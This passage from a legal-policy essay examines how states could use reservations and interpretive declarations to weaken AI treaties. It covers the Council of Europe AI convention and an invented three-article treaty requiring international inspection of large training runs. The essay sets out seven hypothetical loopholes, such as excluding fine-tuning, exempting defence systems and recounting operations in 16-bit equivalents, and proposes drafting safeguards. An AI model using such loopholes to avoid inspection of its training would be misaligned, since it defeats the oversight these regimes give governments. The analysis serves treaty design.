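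The other eighteen signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, have lodged no declarations. Each must declare its choice on private companies by the time it ratifies.

### Do the options hollow out the duties?

Critics objected most to the choice about private companies. The Parliamentary Assembly called it "a significant loophole", since companies develop and use many AI systems, and urged all member states to apply the full duties to companies. A network of European human rights institutions saw "an important protection gap". Before the last round of talks, EDPS (2024), the EU's data protection supervisor, warned more broadly that the convention's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead parties to apply it in different ways.

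Some critics also disliked how governments reached the compromise. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), the report behind the Assembly's opinion, called scope "the most challenging and disputed provision" of the negotiations. A drafting group open only to potential parties settled it so late that the full committee had no time for a meaningful debate.

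The negotiators' defence is that the convention had to suit very different countries. The explanatory report justifies the parties' flexibility by citing the diversity of their legal systems, and justifies the federal reservation by citing the aim of bringing in as many states as possible. The Assembly accepted part of this argument, acknowledging that the drafters had to accommodate different legal and political traditions.

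The results so far support the defence only modestly. Five of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that negotiated the convention have signed it, including the United States, but none has ratified it in more than two years. The option has also done little damage so far, because the only party, the EU, chose to apply the main duties to most companies in its market.

In an open letter to the US Secretary of State, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, the signatories argued that if the United States was worried about its domestic law, it should take an exception for itself and not ask every other country "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". They in effect preferred an open American reservation to an option for everyone. Other governments could have objected to a reservation, and only the United States would have had the weaker duty. Under the adopted text, any party can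 choose the weaker duty, and the others have no ground to object.

The option has one advantage over a reservation, because a party that chooses the option must still address the risks from private companies and report on what it has done. A reservation could have removed the subject entirely. The Assembly hoped that these reports and pressure from other parties would gradually lead governments to do more. The Conference of the Parties, which is supposed to review the reports, cannot meet until the convention enters into force.

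## How understandings could evade a no-reservations clause in an AI treaty

The Council of Europe's convention covers how governments and companies use AI. No treaty yet limits how powerful a system developers may build, but several prominent people called for such limits in late 2026.

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office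 at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomed it but wanted a global agreement, and asked what the limits would be, how anyone would measure them and who would monitor compliance. A government that wanted an exemption would look for it in the answers to those questions.

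So far, AI companies' commitments are voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. An agreement that American executives signed with President Trump in September dealt mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

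### What the draft agreements provide

Researchers have already drafted AI treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft in fifteen articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI before it is safe. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and track the chips they need. A training run is the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

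None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions reservations or interpretive declarations. The ordinary rule would therefore apply, and a party could make any reservation compatible with the agreement's object and purpose. A state could probably refuse the duty to offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers, since the limits on training would survive without it. An exemption for military data centres would almost certainly fail that test. Guideline 3.1.5.6 of the International Law Commission requires states to consider how a treaty's obligations depend on each other when they assess a reservation, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept limits that the other could escape.

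If the United States and China first concluded the agreement alone, a statement by either asking for a change would amount to an offer to renegotiate, not a reservation (guideline 1.6.1). If one side made an interpretive declaration and the other accepted it, the declaration would become an authentic interpretation of the treaty (guideline 1.6.3). The bilateral stage would be a good time to settle doubtful words, because each government would need only the other's approval.

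### A model treaty

Suppose a larger group of governments agreed on three short articles:

1. Each party shall allow international inspectors to examine every training run of more than 10²⁴ operations within its jurisdiction or control, before the run starts and while it lasts.
2. No party shall assist anyone to carry out such a run without inspection.
3. This treaty is not subject to reservations.

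An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who would ban all training above it. They estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that amount, so Article 1 would cover every leading developer.

Seven parties then each attach a statement. The treaty and the statements are invented, and no court or government has ruled on statements like these. The classifications apply the Guide to Practice, and another lawyer might disagree with some of them. The drafting answers are suggestions, except those that Scher and colleagues included in their draft.

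### "Training" excludes fine-tuning

A party could declare that it understands "training run" to mean a model's initial training and not its later fine-tuning. After training a model on a huge body of data, developers fine-tune it (also called post-training) to improve particular skills or change its behaviour.

Judging by the three articles alone, a statement that "training" excludes fine-tuning is an interpretive declaration, though probably a wrong one. People sometimes use "training" for the first stage alone, so the reading is arguable, and when a treaty forbids reservations, a statement about it is presumed not to be a reservation. The better reading is that "training" includes fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters and Article 1 distinguishes runs only by their size.

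If nobody reacted to the understanding, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit, and then use 5 × 10²⁴ on what it called fine-tuning, all without being inspected. The other parties might not notice, because the state could truthfully report that it had no initial run above the limit.

Defining "training run" in the treaty would solve most of this problem. Scher and colleagues define it as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. They set a stricter compute limit, 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, because many powerful models are already free to download and governments could prevent large modifications to them even though nobody can stop people from using them. If Article 1 contained this definition, a declaration that excluded fine-tuning from training would contradict the text and be a disguised reservation, whereas without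 the definition the same wording could pass as an interpretation.

The definition has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a government could describe one long programme of fine-tuning as ten short ones. The treaty should include a rule that counts such runs together.

### Defence systems fall outside

Another party understands the treaty "not to apply to systems developed for national defence". This is a disguised reservation, because Article 1 covers every run above the limit within a party's jurisdiction and its wording cannot be read to allow a military exception. The state might cite the Council of Europe's convention, but that convention expressly excludes defence, whereas Article 1 does not.

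This statement could do the most damage of the seven. A defence ministry could sign a contract with a commercial laboratory and bring the country's largest training runs under the exemption. Rival governments would suspect this even if it were untrue, and would want the same exemption. Inspectors would soon be able to examine only the projects that least worried other governments.

The treaty should specify that it covers military systems and give sensitive sites their own inspection procedure. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring at these sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They concede that unequal treatment could make the agreement less viable if governments saw it as unfair. A separate procedure is still better than an exemption by declaration, because it would be open to every party and have limits the others had agreed to.

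### National audits are equivalent

A third state declares that audits by its own AI authority are equivalent to the inspections in Article 1. Under guideline 1.1.2 this is a reservation, because the treaty requires international inspectors and the state is offering its own auditors instead. If Article 1 had required only "inspection", without specifying by whom, the state could plausibly have argued that it was interpreting the word.

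If the other parties did not object to the statement, they would receive certificates they could not check, from auditors employed by a government with an interest in the result. Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that allow independent audits, but a government's audit of its own leading company would hardly be independent.

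The treaty should therefore name the inspectors. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present and both approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. Smaller countries may dislike having those two governments decide for them, and an international inspectorate would suit them better. The treaty could also let a technical body recognize a national audit scheme after testing it. A state with good auditors could then lawfully use them, but could not certify its own scheme.

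### Duties are subject to secrecy law

A fourth party promises to carry out the treaty "in accordance with its laws on state and commercial secrets". This is a disguised reservation because it explains no term in the treaty and would let the secrecy law prevail if that law forbade inspectors to see the training code. Uruguay's declaration to the Rome Statute has the same defect. A milder statement, that inspectors must pass a security check before entering a site, might only describe how the state will carry out its duties, as long as the check did not keep qualified inspectors out.

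The statement would probably fail even without Article 3. The International Law Commission's Guideline 3.1.5.5 permits reservations that preserve specific rules of national law already in force only if they leave the treaty's essential elements intact. This party has named no specific rule, its wording would cover future secrecy laws as well as current ones, and inspection is the treaty's central purpose.

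The effects of such an understanding might stay hidden for years. A government could admit inspectors to ordinary commercial runs, build a good compliance record, and then classify the run that other governments most wanted to inspect.

Governments have real secrets to protect, so the treaty needs its own confidentiality rules. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors supervised access to code and data, log that access, and forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data. If a state did not give the agreement's technical body enough access, the body could refuse to let the run go ahead. This is the most useful part of their answer because a state could keep its secret only by giving up the run.

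### Consent depends on one reading of "inspection"

A fifth state ratifies "on condition that" inspection means visits to the site and excludes remote monitoring. This is a conditional interpretive declaration, which is subject to the rules on reservations, so Article 3 forbids it even if the reading is correct. The reading may well be correct, since Article 1 refers to inspectors and mentions no cameras or sensors. The treaty would have allowed the state to offer the same reading without the condition.

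The condition also puts in doubt whether the state has joined the treaty, because it is good evidence that the state does not intend to be bound without it. If nobody raised the matter, the state could take part in meetings and read the other parties' reports for years. When inspectors later wanted to install a sensor, the state could reply that it had never agreed to the sensor, or that it had never been a party.

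An annex listing the permitted methods would remove most of the reason for the condition. Scher and colleagues list methods including in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power-use measurements and reruns of declared computations, and would let the technical body update the list. The treaty should also bar the depositary from counting a conditional ratification until the state drops the condition. Governments usually resist giving depositaries such power, but here the depositary would only check for an express condition and would not have to judge whether the state's reading of the treaty was right.

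### Computing power for an ally is not assistance

A sixth party understands that supplying computing power to an ally outside the treaty is not "assistance" under Article 2. If the party sells chips to an ally for general use and knows of no particular training run, it can fairly argue that it has not assisted one. But the statement also covers a party that supplies chips knowing that the ally will use them for a large uninspected run. Computing power is one of the main things such a run needs, so supplying it is assistance on any ordinary reading. To that extent the statement is a disguised reservation, like Australia's narrow definition of "assist" under the mine ban.

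The statement would not help the party if the ally rented machines inside the party's territory, because the run would then be within the party's jurisdiction and Article 1 would require inspection regardless of what "assist" meant.

If other governments accepted the statement in practice, companies could move their largest training runs to a friendly country that had never joined. The chips, and perhaps the engineers, would still come from a party to the treaty.

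Scher and colleagues guard against such understandings in two ways. They list the kinds of help with prohibited research that are banned, including funding, hosting, teaching and providing controlled chips, and they regulate chip sales separately, with a presumption against any sale to a state outside the agreement. The separate rule is the stronger safeguard because nobody has to prove what the seller knew. If some governments insist on an exception for allies, they should negotiate it into the text, as governments did for joint military operations in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

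### A later change in how to count

Three years after joining, a seventh party informs the depositary that it will count operations "in 16-bit equivalents". A chip can do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than on numbers stored in 16, with some loss of precision. The party proposes to weight each operation by its number of bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one.

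Suppose one of its companies plans a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, all with 8-bit numbers. A plain count puts the run 60 per cent above the limit. By the party's new method it comes to

1.6 × 10²⁴ × 8/16 = 0.8 × 10²⁴,

which is 20 per cent below the limit, and no inspector comes. With 4-bit numbers each operation would count as a quarter, so the company could perform up to 4 × 10²⁴ operations without inspection, four times the limit in the treaty.

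This statement is a late, disguised reservation. Article 1 counts operations, and a multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is one operation. The state can reasonably argue on technical grounds that a less precise operation does less work, but that is a reason to negotiate a different unit. If Article 1 had referred to "an equivalent amount of computation", the statement would have been an arguable interpretation, which the state could make at any time. Even then, if the state's own reports from the first three years used the plain count, they would be evidence against that interpretation.

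If no other party objected, the limit would rise for that party whenever its engineers moved to a less precise format. Other parties would then have a strong reason to adopt the same method.

The draft by Scher and colleagues already addresses this problem by counting operations both as a plain total and as 16-bit equivalents, and using the higher figure. The company's run would count as 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and need inspection. The rule also covers runs that look small on a plain count. For example, a run of 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations with 32-bit numbers comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ if operations are weighted by bits, as the draft does when it measures the capacity of chips.

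### Precise definitions and a body to update them

Definitions are the best available safeguard because they help before any dispute begins. They turn a doubtful reading into an obvious contradiction, as with fine-tuning, which a small foreign ministry can spot without technical experts. Scher and colleagues observe that numerical caps prevent disputes over vaguer language, and cite the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The counting example shows that a cap prevents such disputes only if the treaty also defines the unit.

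AI definitions will quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the treaty was signed, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ operations could reach a level of ability that required 10²⁴ at signing. Governments cannot renegotiate and ratify a treaty at that pace, so a technical body would have to update the limits and definitions. In the draft, the body's director-general can make urgent changes immediately, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

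A parliament may not like a limit that foreign officials can lower after it votes on the treaty, and might attach an understanding that no update binds the country without its consent. In its understanding on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US Senate threatened only that the country would withdraw, but a country that claimed the right to stay in the treaty and ignore an update would be making a disguised reservation. Negotiators could avoid this by letting a party reject an update within a fixed time, provided it carries out no runs above the new limit while the others discuss the matter.

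### Restricting declarations

Under guideline 3.5 of the International Law Commission, a treaty can forbid interpretive declarations as well as reservations. A ban limited to the articles on definitions and inspection would make sense, because a statement about those articles would be prohibited whether it clarified or modified the text, and nobody would have to decide which it did.

A ban on interpretive declarations would also block honest ones, such as a government's explanation of which ministry would receive inspectors. And it would not stop states from holding private interpretations. The United States never deposited its answers to allies' questions about nuclear sharing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a strict ban would give governments a further reason to keep such interpretations in letters to their allies. Other parties can at least oppose a bad declaration if it is in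 the treaty's official record. If negotiators adopt the ban, they should also give parties the right to put questions to the technical body and require it to publish its answers.

A less drastic option is for the treaty to require each state to make any declaration when it joins. Under guideline 2.4.7, a later declaration would then be inadmissible if even one other party objected to its lateness. That would stop the statement about 16-bit equivalents without an argument over whether it was a reservation. A better rule would require states to circulate draft declarations some months before ratifying, because other governments tend to be reluctant to drive a new party away once it has ratified. The Southeast Asian governments, for example, learned of the nuclear powers' planned reservations before signature, when they could still refuse them.

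A deadline poses a problem because some questions will arise only after states join. For example, a new way of training models could leave every party unsure what the text requires. Those questions should go to the technical body, which can give all parties the same answer.

### Binding interpretation and quick decisions

The parties could authorize a body to give interpretations that bind them all. This would deal with the circularity in the Guide's test, because anyone could compare a statement with the body's interpretation of "training". The draft by Scher and colleagues partly does this by letting a division of the technical body interpret the categories of restricted research and letting the Executive Council rule on violations.

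However, the council makes such decisions by consensus, so while the United States and China were its only members, neither could be found in violation without its own agreement. Challenge inspections of suspected sites also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all of the technical body's information and letting them verify compliance with their own intelligence services. That may reassure both countries, but it gives a third country little protection against an American or Chinese understanding.

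Speed matters more in an AI treaty than in most older treaties, because a developer could finish a large training run within the twelve months that states have to object to a reservation. Under the draft, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, compared with ten days for a similar reply under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is enough time to explain a data centre's electricity use, but probably not to settle a dispute about the law of treaties.

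A small standing panel of lawyers and engineers could classify disputed statements within, say, thirty days. The treaty should forbid the disputed training run from starting until the panel has decided. This would give the declaring state a reason to want a quick decision, when it would otherwise gain from every week of delay.

### The two-thirds rule

The 1965 convention against racial discrimination offers another model. Its Article 20 forbids reservations that are incompatible with the convention's object and purpose or that would inhibit the work of the bodies it created. A reservation falls under this ban if at least two-thirds of the parties object to it, so other governments can settle the question together without a court.

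In practice the threshold has been far too high. The convention has more than 180 parties, so over 120 would have to object, and no reservation has ever drawn that many objections. Even Pakistan's declaration to the Terrorist Bombings Convention drew reactions from only nineteen states. Most governments do nothing, which helps the reserving state because silence counts in its favour. If too few states object, the reserving state can even claim that the other parties have cleared its statement.

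An AI treaty could keep the vote but stop counting silence as acceptance. Any party could refer a suspect statement, whatever it was called, to a meeting of the parties. The statement would have no effect unless two-thirds of those voting found it to be a genuine interpretation. The seven statements would probably get different results. The exemption for defence would be unlikely to win a majority outside the declaring state's alliances, while the reading of "inspection" as site visits might pass if the state that made it dropped the condition.

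In any vote on an interpretation, governments would side with their friends. A majority could reject a sound interpretation by an unpopular state or approve a bad one by a popular ally. An expert panel is therefore the better choice to judge interpretations, with a vote as the fallback if governments refuse to accept a panel.

### What the safeguards would cost

Each safeguard makes the treaty harder to join. A government that cannot make a reservation, attach a declaration or veto an update may decide to stay outside, and an AI treaty without the United States or China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Their draft offers an unusual incentive to join, because states outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips from the parties.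 That could persuade most countries, but it would work less well on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which is developing its own supply.

Powerful states are also the least likely to accept binding rulings by a judge. Several have already kept disputes about military activities away from the law of the sea tribunals, and they would presumably want the same exclusion for military AI. If negotiators have to choose, they should give up binding rulings before the rule that no large run starts without the inspectors' approval. Under that rule, a state relying on a doubtful reading of the treaty would have to persuade the inspectors first, and the other parties would not need to win a case against it.

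Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer, as they did with "nuclear explosion" in the test-ban treaty. Demanding a definition of every term in an AI treaty could cause the negotiations to fail. Vagueness would do little harm in some provisions, such as those on how often the parties must report or how they share the cost of inspectors.

Vagueness about which training runs need inspection would be especially dangerous in an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Under their draft, parties would presume that unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence, and as a last resort they could respond with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. A government might train a model relying on its own understanding of "training", to which no party had objected, and then find that a rival had never accepted that understanding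 and regarded the data centre as a target.
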